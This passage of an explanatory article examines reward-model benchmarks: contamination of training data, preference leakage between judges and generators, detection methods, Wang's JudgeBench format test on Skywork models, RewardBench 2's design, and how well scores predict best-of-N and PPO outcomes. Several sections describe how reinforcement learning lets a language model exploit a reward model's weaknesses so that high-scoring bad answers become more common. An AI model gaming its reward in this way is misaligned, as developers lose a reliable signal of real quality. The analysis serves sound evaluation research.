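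These figures concern tests of chat models, but preference benchmarks reuse the same prompts. RewardBench's Chat pairs draw on AlpacaEval, its code pairs extend HumanEval, and RM-Bench uses AlpacaEval and MATH. The public data used to train a reward model may therefore include many of these prompts, as may the data used earlier to train its base model. As in the Skywork case, that doesn't mean the training data includes the benchmark's answers or labels.

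For *Tulu 3*, Ai2 considered a dataset contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any benchmark. The team dropped some of these datasets and removed only the matching examples from others, including 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR. Its chat models scored slightly lower on average after several rounds of this cleaning. The drop could have come from removing contamination or from losing useful training examples.

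### Training on the same kind of prompts

A model can also gain an advantage from data that resemble a test without containing its items. To study this, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena conversations. They then had GPT-4o compare each model's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

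| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU scores fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the Arena gains don't carry over to other tasks.

Arena, the organization that runs the site, objected that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and a model as the judge, so it doesn't show how people would vote on the live site. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but some prompts on the live site also repeat. In the 197,217 single-message conversations that Singh and colleagues had access to, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% with close variants included.

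The claim that the gains don't carry over is weaker. MMLU tests knowledge through multiple-choice questions, so a model can get better at chat without scoring higher on it. Results from *Tulu 3* suggest that training on real conversations helps with chat more generally. When Ai2 removed the WildChat conversations from its training data, its smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 12.4% to 7.5%, while its MMLU score fell by only about a point. WildChat doesn't come from Arena, and it isn't among the datasets that Ai2 found to overlap with AlpacaEval. A second chat benchmark with unrelated prompts would have shown how much of the improvement in the Arena experiment was specific to Arena.

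*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* (2025) describes the issue as "training on the test task". This is harder to call cheating than training on the test items, because a developer who wants a good chatbot has good reason to train on real conversations. But it still makes comparisons misleading. If one reward model trained on Arena votes and another didn't, a benchmark made from different Arena votes would favour the first, even with every shared prompt removed. Someone choosing a model for medical questions would learn little from the first model's lead.

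### Preference leakage

Training data and a test can also reflect the same model's preferences. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied tests in which the judge is the same as, or related to, the model that generated the training data. The trained model, or student, picks up the generator's style, and the judge may reward it for that style.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and trained a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained copies against one another on the prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

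To measure the bias for two judges, let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of model i. For the first student, the excess is

(W(1, 1) − A) / A, where A = (W(1, 1) + W(1, 2)) / 2.

The preference leakage score is the average of this and the same quantity for the second student. The score is zero if the judges agree, and 20% if each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge's student 40%.

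| Judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

These are averages over the two benchmarks. The measure reflects only disagreement between two judges, so it can't separate quality from a style they both favour. The near-zero scores in the last row therefore don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are unbiased.

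The bias also appeared when the judge and generator were different but related. For the Mistral students, the score was 8.9% when GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the original judges, and 2.8% when GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro did. The bias also grew with the share of the training data that came from the generator, and Li, Sun and colleagues found no share below which it clearly disappeared.

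Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their original style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges couldn't reliably identify their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier picked the correct student out of three 82% of the time.

The result most relevant to preference benchmarks comes from a version of the experiment in which the generators supplied labels instead of answers. The students first trained on human-written data, then on each generator's choices between pairs of answers. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%, so shared labels had a much weaker effect than shared answers, at least on chat models. A reward model might inherit more, because it learns only to reproduce the labeller's choices.

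A search for matching text would miss this kind of advantage. For example, it would miss any advantage that reward models trained on GPT-4's labels have on the Chat Hard pairs whose labels GPT-4 decided. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, so a benchmark can limit it by using pairs whose labels people can check without a model.

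## Can contamination be detected or avoided when training data are secret?

Researchers could count the overlaps in Skywork's 2024 data and in RLAIF-V because both datasets are public. Many developers release a reward model's weights but not its training data. Outsiders then have no training data to compare with the benchmark. Even a developer who publishes every preference pair may not know what data the base model was trained on.

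### What text matching misses

Even when the training data are available, a search for shared runs of words can miss copies of benchmark questions. Suppose a benchmark includes the question "Which of these gases makes up most of the air on Earth?" with the options oxygen, nitrogen, argon and carbon dioxide, in that order. A training set contains the same question with nitrogen listed first, so the longest run the two versions share is the 12 words of the question. A filter that requires 13 shared consecutive words misses this copy, while one that requires seven finds it. Both filters miss a paraphrase such as "What is the most abundant gas in our atmosphere?" because it doesn't share even two consecutive words with the original.

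Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, points out that a language model can now produce such paraphrases with no effort. He adds that a multiple-choice question may escape detection if its options are labeled "a." instead of "A)". That depends on the filter. The script that found the RewardBench overlaps ignores punctuation and one-letter words, so it would still detect a question if only the labels had changed.

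### Comparing meanings instead of words

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. To compare two lists, *u* and *v*, researchers usually calculate their cosine similarity,

(u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. A paraphrase can score high on this measure without sharing any run of words with the original.

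In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers mainly on Chatbot Arena votes. A router is a model that decides whether to send a question to an expensive language model or a cheap one. To check for contamination, the researchers used embeddings to compare each test question with all the training data, and discarded any question whose similarity to a training example reached 0.95. Removing test questions rather than training examples avoids retraining, but models with different training data end up with different test sets.

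A threshold of 0.95 is strict, since the closest Arena prompt to an MMLU question had a similarity of only 0.48 on average. Close copies will exceed the threshold, but a loose paraphrase may not, and a lower threshold would also flag different questions on the same subject. Embeddings may also miss small differences that matter, such as a changed number in a mathematics problem. This is a serious weakness for a preference benchmark, because the chosen and rejected answers sometimes differ by a single word.

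A model can also benefit from training data that pass the check. Routers trained only on Arena votes did little better than chance on MMLU. Ong and colleagues then added about 1,500 questions from MMLU's validation set, less than 2% of the training data. With these questions, the best router could make up half the difference in quality between the cheaper model and the expensive one by sending 35% of questions to the expensive model, down from 45%.

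Embedding search is therefore a partial answer to paraphrase, but it still requires the training data.

### Wang's test on JudgeBench

Researchers who can't see the training data can still test the model, for example by changing a detail of the benchmark that doesn't affect which answer is better. A model that judges the content should score about the same after the change, while one that has adapted to the benchmark's details may score lower.

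Zhilin Wang, who also led the work on HelpSteer3-Preference, tried to detect contamination in July 2025. Skywork had just released its second generation of reward models, and he thought the results looked too good. The scores on JudgeBench, which pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, particularly surprised him. Its 154 knowledge pairs use questions from MMLU-Pro. On these, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (the 40M model) scored 79.9%, according to Liu and colleagues, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 67.5% at its highest setting. o3-mini can write thousands of words of reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas the 40M model writes none. On JudgeBench's reasoning pairs, o3-mini scored higher, with 89.8% against the 40M model's 78.6%.

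The knowledge prompts all end with an instruction to write the letter of the answer five times in a row, as in KKKKK. JudgeBench's builders probably added it to make the answers easier for a program to read. MMLU-Pro's own instructions don't include it. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers. Each answer still gave its letter once, so the correct answers were still correct. He then tested five Skywork models of about the same size on both versions:

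| Skywork model | Base model | Points lost | Score with repeated letters | Score without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0.1 (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 58.5 | 53.0 |
| v0.2 (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 59.7 | 53.9 |
| V2, standard | Qwen3 8B | 5.9 | 69.5 | 63.6 |
| V2, standard | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| V2, 40M | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 | 80.5 | 66.9 |

Skywork released the v0.1 model's training data in September 2024, a month before JudgeBench came out, so the model is very unlikely to have trained on JudgeBench's pairs. It still lost 5.5 points, so a drop of about this size probably comes from the edit itself, perhaps because the repeated letters make an answer's conclusion easier to find.

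The 40M model lost about 21 pairs, while the others lost seven to nine. Its score fell nine points more than that of the standard Llama version, which was trained on less data. If no pair changed from wrong to right, the standard error of that difference is about three points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If many pairs changed in both directions, the standard error is larger and the evidence is weaker.

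The result suggests that the 40M model had adapted to the format of these questions, but doesn't show how. The model may have trained on JudgeBench's pairs, on other questions with the same instruction, or on data that taught it to reward any answer with a conspicuous conclusion. Wang concludes only that the model "possibly (but not definitively)" trained on benchmark data.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by writing new pairs from other exam questions and adding the same instruction. If the 40M model did as well on the new pairs as on JudgeBench's, it would have learned the format. If it did well only on JudgeBench's pairs, it would probably have memorized them.

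Even on the edited pairs, the 40M model scores 13 points higher than the better of the two 2024 models. Whatever caused the extra drop, most of the improvement since 2024 doesn't depend on the repeated letters.

### How Skywork made and checked its data

Liu and colleagues attribute their results to careful selection from public data. In the first of two stages, they repeatedly searched for preference pairs like those their current reward model got wrong. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. People labelled some of them, and language models labelled the rest, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Fewer than 20 annotators took part, over about nine months.

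The second stage processed tens of millions of pairs without human help. The team trained a separate reward model only on human-verified pairs. They kept a pair if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage. This left 26 million pairs, which they used to train the standard models. The 40M model, which they call experimental, also trained on pairs from the 14 million they had discarded, with the labels swapped.

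In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unselected pairs to the training data hardly improved the average benchmark score. Carefully selected data did much better, and about 290,000 pairs of it were enough to beat the best previous open reward model. This is some evidence against contamination, because if copies of benchmark pairs in the public pool had produced the high scores, the unselected data should have raised the average as well. However, selection could have made any copies more useful by removing the noise around them.

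To remove contamination, the team deleted training examples that shared a run of 13 words with the first user message of any benchmark prompt. About 23% of the flagged examples were false alarms. The team later searched both prompts and answers for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, and a large Qwen model judged that none of the matches were real. This later check would catch the reordered question about gases, but it could still miss a thorough paraphrase.

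The filter also makes Wang's result harder to explain. The JudgeBench instruction contains a run of more than 13 words, so the filter should have flagged any training prompt that opened with a question in that format. Some of these prompts may have been restored as false alarms because they shared JudgeBench's instruction but not its questions. The repeated letters could also have remained in answers, which the original filter didn't search. Outsiders can't investigate either possibility, because Skywork had not released the dataset when Wang wrote and had no plans to do so.

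Wang also suspected contamination in the base model, because Llama 3.1 8B did much better than the newer Qwen3 8B. When both were trained on the same 26 million pairs, Llama led by 10.2 points on RM-Bench and 6.6 on JudgeBench. Wang gives larger gaps of 13.4 and 10 points, but those compare Qwen with the 40M Llama model, which had extra training data. Malik and colleagues found a similar gap on RewardBench 2, where most prompts were new. After training on Skywork's 2024 data, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 6 points higher than one built on Qwen 2.5 7B. When they added a second dataset, the gap disappeared. Llama's advantage may therefore be due more to how well a base model suits particular data than to contamination.

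### Benchmarks newer than the model

A model can't have trained on a benchmark that didn't exist when the model's developers collected their data. RewardBench 2 appeared in June 2025, about a month before Skywork's new models, so its prompts had little time to spread. The new standard Llama model scored 84.1%, compared with 71.8% for Skywork's 2024 model with the same base. This 12-point gain on such a recent test is good evidence of real progress.

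Some researchers now choose benchmarks by date. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built judges at Alibaba from base models released in January 2025 and tested them only on benchmarks released since December 2024. This excluded RewardBench, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, among others, and left seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2.

Their rule protects against leaks into the base model, but not into the preference data the team added later. Their 164,062 training pairs include 36,255 from HelpSteer3 and 12,000 from the training portion of LitBench, a collection of creative writing. Both are also among the seven benchmarks. The training and test pairs are separate but come from the same sources, which may favour these judges over models trained on other data. A safer rule would use the date of the newest training data of any kind.

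A recent release date also doesn't make the contents new. A benchmark from 2025 may consist of prompts that have been online since 2023.

### Private tests and labels for open data

Keeping a test private prevents developers from training on it directly. Wang suggests doing this for some reward-model benchmarks, as Scale AI does with its SEAL leaderboards. But outsiders then can't look for mislabelled pairs, and hard preference data may contain many. Organizers can run an open-weight reward model on their own computers, which keeps the questions secret, but testing a commercial judge usually means sending the questions to the company that made it.

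Liu and colleagues report that on Skywork's own private test, their standard Llama version agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. This supports their claim of real progress, but the developers ran the test themselves and didn't report a result for the 40M model.

Wang's more immediate proposal is to label every model on a leaderboard as open-source (with both training data and weights published), open-weight or closed-source. RewardBench already had a warning flag for models with contaminated data, but Wang argues that such a flag gives developers a reason to hide their data. Developers who publish only the weights probably won't get the flag, even if their data are contaminated.

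He compares the situation to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers of used cars can't tell good ones from bad, so they won't pay full price for a good one and honest sellers leave. Similarly, developers who share their data may give up if they keep losing to models that nobody can check. Labels would show readers which scores outsiders can investigate, though they wouldn't detect contamination. They would be more informative if they also covered the base model, whose training data are often secret even when the preference data are public.

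### How Ai2 built RewardBench 2

A benchmark builder can also start with prompts that nobody has published. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unreleased questions that WildChat collected from chatbot users. Malik and colleagues first sorted a pool of questions by quality and topic, using both software and their own judgement. They compared the prompts with twenty widely used tests of chat models and made sure that none overlapped. After more checks by hand, about 3,000 candidates became 1,865 prompts in six domains:

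| Domain | Prompts | Source of prompts | What makes an answer bad | How the builders checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | WildChat | A factual error | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | WildChat, with an added rule | It breaks the rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | A program tested the rule |
| Math | 183 | WildChat | A wrong result | Majority vote of models, then people checked every item |
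| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot, an existing dataset | It complies when it shouldn't | GPT-4o with written criteria, and people checked half |
| Focus | 495 | WildChat | It responds to a slightly different prompt | People checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Written by the researchers | It is wrong, while several others are right | People checked the items |

The comparison with twenty tests only keeps RewardBench 2 separate from the tests that researchers use to measure whether a reward model is useful in practice. It doesn't check any training data. Protection against contamination comes from using unpublished prompts, so it doesn't cover the Safety prompts, which make up 24% of the benchmark and were already public.

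The answers come from people and 20 models. Malik and colleagues wanted this variety because, when they tested reward models on answers from eight language models, each reward model tended to rank answers from its own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. If one family had written all the good answers, reward models built on that family would have had an advantage even without contamination.

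Except in Ties, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, and a model must rank the good answer first to get the item right. A Ties prompt, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, has several good answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. If red scores 3.0, green 2.6 and brown 1.0, the model passes. If green scores only 1.5, the model still ranks the colours correctly, but it fails because the gap between red and green (1.5) is larger than the gap between green and brown (0.5).

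### Harder content or a harder format?

When each item has one good answer and three bad ones, guessing gets 25% of items right, instead of 50% with two answers. A model that beats each bad answer 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the items right.

Taking the cube root of a score reverses the same calculation. The table shows the results for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which scored 95.1% on the original RewardBench. It leaves out Ties, which has a different scoring rule.

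| Domain | Score with four answers | Implied accuracy per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.1 | 90.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 41.9 | 74.8 |
| Math | 69.9 | 88.7 |
| Safety | 96.4 | 98.8 |
| Focus | 90.3 | 96.7 |
| Average | 74.5 | 89.9 |

By this estimate, harder content explains only about 5 points of the fall from 95.1% to 74.5%, and the format explains the other 15. Most of the harder content is in precise instruction following.

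The estimate exaggerates the format's effect because the three comparisons aren't independent. They all involve the same good answer, so if a reward model scores that answer too low, the answer may lose to all three bad ones. A model that scores answers at random wins each comparison half the time. If the results were independent, it would win all three 12.5% of the time, but its true chance is 25%. If the three comparisons always had the same result, accuracy per comparison would equal the four-answer score, and the whole fall would come from harder content. The true split between format and content is somewhere between these two cases. Anyone with a reward model's scores for the individual answers can find it by comparing the good answer with each bad one separately.

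The four-answer format does not protect against contamination and can increase its effect. Suppose a model has memorized the good answers to a tenth of the prompts. In a test with two answers, its accuracy on those prompts might rise from 90% to 100%, which adds 1 point to its overall score. With four answers, it would rise from 73% to 100%, which adds 2.7 points.

### How long do new prompts stay clean?

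Malik and colleagues published RewardBench 2 in full in June 2025, under a licence that allows reuse, so its prompts have been public since then. Models whose developers had already collected all their training data are unaffected. For any later model, the prompts may have entered the training data through a copy of the benchmark, a larger collection that includes it, or a language model that reproduces it.

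Scores alone can't reveal contamination. In the benchmark's own paper, the best existing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 77.2%. Skywork's 40M model reached 86.5% a month later. In 2026, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reported 85.1% for its best system, which uses a general language model to grade answers against criteria written for each prompt. Either better methods or gradual leakage could produce scores like these.

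Comparing two methods on the same underlying model gives clearer evidence. The language model in that system, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, scores 80.0% without the written criteria and 85.1% with them. If it had seen some of the prompts in training, both scores would probably benefit, so the 5-point gain is more reliable than the 85.1% itself. Contamination could still affect the gain, since GPT-5 wrote the criteria and could have seen the prompts too.

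A builder could prepare for leaks by publishing only part of a new benchmark. Suppose the builder randomly assigns 1,300 prompts to a public set and keeps 500 private. An uncontaminated model that scores about 80% should do equally well on both, with a standard error of about two points on the difference. If a model scored five or more points higher on the public set, the builder would have good reason to suspect contamination without seeing its training data. Repeating the comparison for each new model would also show roughly when the public prompts began leaking into training data. A smaller advantage could go unnoticed, and the builder would have to keep the private prompts away from developers throughout.

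## Do harder benchmarks predict which reward model works better in use?

Developers mainly use reward models in two ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model or judge picks one to show the user. In reinforcement learning, developers use the reward model's scores to train the language model. A benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model if reward models that score higher on it tend to give better results in at least one of these uses.

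### Why accuracy on fixed pairs may not carry over

In both uses, the reward model ranks answers that aren't in the benchmark and that come from the developer's own language models, usually all from the same one. A benchmark's answers may come from much older models, or from someone who inserted an error into a good answer.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, an October 2026 study, found that reward models were much better at detecting an inserted error than at finding the most truthful of 16 ordinary captions. The researchers had a model write 16 captions for each image, then made copies of the captions with a single error added. Every reward model tested ranked an original above its own altered copy at least 93% of the time. But when the same reward models picked the best of the 16 real captions, their picks were no more accurate than the model's default caption. Between 35% and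 40% of the default captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, and perfect selection would have cut this to between 6% and 9%.

Best-of-N selection also picks only the highest-scoring answer, so rare scoring errors can affect many of its choices. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives its highest scores to one kind of bad answer, which makes up 2% of what the language model writes. Only about 4% of random pairs contain one bad answer and one good one, so pairwise accuracy is still 96%. But with 16 answers, there is a 28% chance that at least one is bad in this way, and whenever that happens, the reward model will pick a bad answer. With 64 answers, the chance is 73%.

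Reinforcement learning can make this worse. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method, the language model writes new answers throughout training and the reward model scores them (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024). If a kind of bad answer earns high scores, training makes it more common. The reward model then has to score answers increasingly unlike those in any benchmark.

The size of the scores also matters in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work that found that results depend on how widely a reward model's scores vary among answers to the same prompt, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. If all the answers get nearly the same score, the training signal is weak, even if the answers are ranked perfectly.

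### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

The most direct check is to train a language model with each reward model and see which result people prefer. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did this to validate their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts:

- **Human preference** consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users on answers from 20 strong models. The researchers sampled the votes at random, apart from balancing the models and removing duplicates and unsafe or private material.
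- **Correctness** has 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, including MATH and MMLU-Pro. Each prompt comes with 32 answers from a single model.

Neither part selects pairs that reward models get wrong. The correctness part has a mild difficulty filter, which generally drops a prompt if fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its answers are right, but the filter depends on the model that wrote the answers.

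The experiment had four steps:

1. Have Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Have each of nine reward models score the answers. The top-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and another from a random place in the ranking becomes the rejected one.
3. Train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs.
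4. Put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena, along with three unmodified models, and collect votes.

Users cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. The table shows the resulting Arena scores next to each reward model's average accuracy on PPE's correctness tests.

| Reward model | PPE correctness accuracy | Arena score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
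| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Llama scored 1178 without any of this training, so training with the last four reward models did not measurably improve it. Those four include the two Skywork models, which scored 92.5 and 93.8 on RewardBench. Across these nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena scores.

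Simple pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena scores. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories of prompt. They suggest that a language model can exploit a weakness in any category during training, so a good average isn't enough. Another measure, which compared the reward model's ranking of the 20 chat models with the voters' ranking, had a correlation close to zero, perhaps because it averages over the individual choices that training depends on.

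The human-preference part is hard mainly because voters disagree. Even Athene-RM-70B matches only 67% of the votes. But there are enough votes that a reward model's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the test can still rank reward models well. Disputed labels do much less harm in a large random sample than in a small subset where a filter has concentrated them.

Nine models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many combinations of measures and categories, and the best of many combinations tends to correlate more strongly than it would on new data. The average correctness accuracies in the table correlate at 0.60 with the Arena scores, but this falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B.

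PPE also closely resembled the use it was meant to predict, since most of the training prompts came from the same collection of Arena conversations as the test votes, and Arena users judged the outcome. A company training a medical chatbot couldn't assume that PPE would predict its results as well. Frick and colleagues add that PPO, which keeps generating new answers during training, may need a reward model with different strengths than DPO does.

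### Evidence from best-of-N selection

Best-of-N experiments take much less compute because they need no training. Li, Wei and colleagues used one to check VL-RewardBench, most of which they had built by adversarial filtering. Two small vision-language models each wrote eight answers to every question in MMMU-Pro, and six judges picked the best by comparing answers in pairs. The correlation between a judge's VL-RewardBench accuracy and the improvement it produced was 0.946 for answers from Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.914 for answers from LLaVA-OneVision. With GPT-4o as the judge, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

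These are high correlations, but with six judges the 95% interval for the lower one runs from about 0.4 to 0.99. The benchmark also takes some of its questions from MMMU-Pro, in the reasoning category that Li, Wei and colleagues didn't filter. A strong model such as GPT-4o can often answer an MMMU-Pro question itself, which helps it recognize a correct answer. Almost any test of general ability might therefore have predicted these results.

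For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues compared far more reward models, 113 in total. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early-stage version of one of Ai2's chat models, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge, instruction following and other skills. They then calculated the score Tulu would get if each reward model picked its answers. These scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2.

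Of the benchmark's parts, Factuality correlated most strongly with results on the seven tests, and Math predicted results well on both mathematics and code. Focus and Ties predicted less well, probably because none of the tests measures those skills directly.

The choice of language model mattered too. Malik and colleagues first tried stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but too many of their 16 answers were correct. When most answers are right, even a poor reward model usually picks a right one, so reward models' results differ little and a benchmark has little to predict. The 0.87 therefore applies to a fairly weak model on tests it often fails. A developer with a strong model would need harder prompts to see the same benefit from a better reward model.

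### Reinforcement learning with RewardBench 2's models

Malik and colleagues also ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting each time from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averages 54.1 on nine tests. The results fall into three groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with training prompts like those in PPO | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
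| The same, but trained on swapped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or trained only on Skywork's data | 5 | 65.8 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 58.5 |

In the first group, the reward model that scored 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced no clearly better chat model than the one that scored 49.8, whose chat model did slightly better. Malik and colleagues conclude that PPO results level off once a reward model is reasonably good. They report the best checkpoint from each run, which may hide some differences, since a worse reward model could do more damage if training continued.

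The last group has the highest benchmark scores but worse results than the first. The reward model with the top score, 72.6, raised Tulu's average by only 0.4 points. It was also the best of the 17 at picking answers in the best-of-16 test, so it wasn't bad at judging Tulu's answers. Malik and colleagues attribute the poor PPO results to cases where the reward model and the chat model started from different models or were trained on different prompts. They repeated the runs for the Llama-based reward models with a setting that let the chat model move further from its starting point, and the gap remained.

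They advise developers to copy a high-scoring reward model's training recipe, with their own chat model as the base, instead of downloading the reward model. This advice is based on only five mismatched reward models, but the drop is large compared with the differences within the first group.

### Five benchmarks as predictors

Malik and colleagues also ran the same 17 reward models on RM-Bench, both parts of PPE and the original RewardBench, so we can compare an easy benchmark with harder ones as predictors. The correlations below are calculated from their published scores, first for all 17 models and then without the three that learned from swapped labels.

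| Benchmark | Best-of-16, all 17 | Best-of-16, without the weak three | PPO, all 17 | PPO, without the weak three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.72 | −0.72 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.85 | −0.72 |
| PPE correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.78 | −0.72 |
| PPE human preference | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.29 |

With all 17 reward models included, every benchmark looks like an excellent predictor, because any of them can identify a model that learned to prefer worse answers. Most developers are choosing among decent reward models, so the columns that exclude the three weak models are more relevant to them.

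In the best-of-16 column without the weak three, all four newer benchmarks predict better than the original RewardBench. This supports replacing RewardBench, but doesn't show that difficulty makes a benchmark predictive. The best predictor is a random sample of votes, and RewardBench 2, designed to be challenging, comes last among the newer four. With only 14 models, many of them nearly identical, the order of those four could easily be due to chance. RewardBench 2 was also at a disadvantage because its authors made sure it shared no prompts with the tests of chat models, whereas RM-Bench and PPE correctness both use prompts from MATH, one of the seven tests in the best-of-16 experiment.

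The negative correlations in the last column come mostly from the mismatched reward models, which scored well on the benchmarks but did badly in PPO, so they don't mean that better judgement makes a reward model worse for training. Among the nine matched reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is weak (−0.26), and the PPO results differ by barely a point.

### When the better selector scores lower

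The October 2026 study of multimodal reward models reports the strongest evidence against relying on benchmark scores. The researchers built reward models by training small scoring layers on top of Qwen3-VL, using captions paired with altered copies. They then tested how well the reward models picked the best of 16 answers on captioning, two sets of exam-like questions, and 500 hard questions about photographs. A reward model's rank on the benchmarks didn't predict its rank at picking answers, in either direction.

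For example, the reward model built on Qwen3-VL 8B scored higher than the one built on Qwen3-VL 2B on VL-RewardBench, and about six points higher on the parts of Multimodal RewardBench where answer length doesn't distort the results. The table shows how often each model picked a correct answer to the hard questions, and the same figure for two methods that need no trained reward model.

| Method of selection | Answers from the 2B model | Answers from the 8B model |
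|---|---|---|
| 2B reward model | 74.2% | 77.6% |
| 8B reward model | 76.2% | 74.0% |
| Answer that untrained Qwen3-VL-2B finds most probable | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Most common answer | 73.6% | 66.8% |

Which reward model was better, and how much using one helped, depended on which model wrote the answers, so a benchmark that tests only the reward model can't predict either. The 8B model often repeated the same wrong answer, so picking the most common answer did worse than every other method. On the exam-like questions, agreement between answers was a good sign that they were correct, and picking the most common one beat the reward model by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

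The researchers also trained two 2B reward models on different quarters of the same caption data. The models scored almost the same on those parts of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the second model led on hallucination pairs, 78.4% to 72.0%, while the first led on reasoning pairs, 63.4% to 56.8%. The researchers present this as evidence that a benchmark score doesn't determine what a reward model has learned. That is true of a single average, but another benchmark revealed the difference, partly through its filtered pairs.

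Finally, they trained a reward model on the kind of comparison it would face in use. They took answers that Qwen3-VL had written, checked them automatically, and paired right answers with wrong ones to the same prompt. For captions, they checked for mentions of objects that weren't in the image. After training on 3,462 of these pairs, the share of captions with such a mention was 5.1 percentage points lower among those the reward model picked than among the default captions. Some training pairs came from the test prompts, so it is fairer to train a version without one of the two caption sets and test it on that set. There, the�reduction was 4.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 6.9.

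The new reward model was better at selecting captions than the caption-trained one it replaced, but scored lower on VL-RewardBench (61.5% against 67.9%). It scored slightly higher on MMRB2's reasoning pairs (53.9% against 53.3%), so the abstract's claim that it scored lower on every reward benchmark is slightly too strong.

The improvement is also narrow. The study used the same automatic check to label the training data and to measure the result. It therefore shows that the picked captions mention fewer absent objects, but not that they are more accurate in general. On the question-answering tests, the new reward model did no better than the 8B one.

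### Do the benchmarks agree with one another?

If two benchmarks rank the same reward models differently, they can't both be good predictors of performance in the same use. Liu and colleagues found many weak correlations among seven text benchmarks, and they warn developers not to judge a reward model by a single benchmark.

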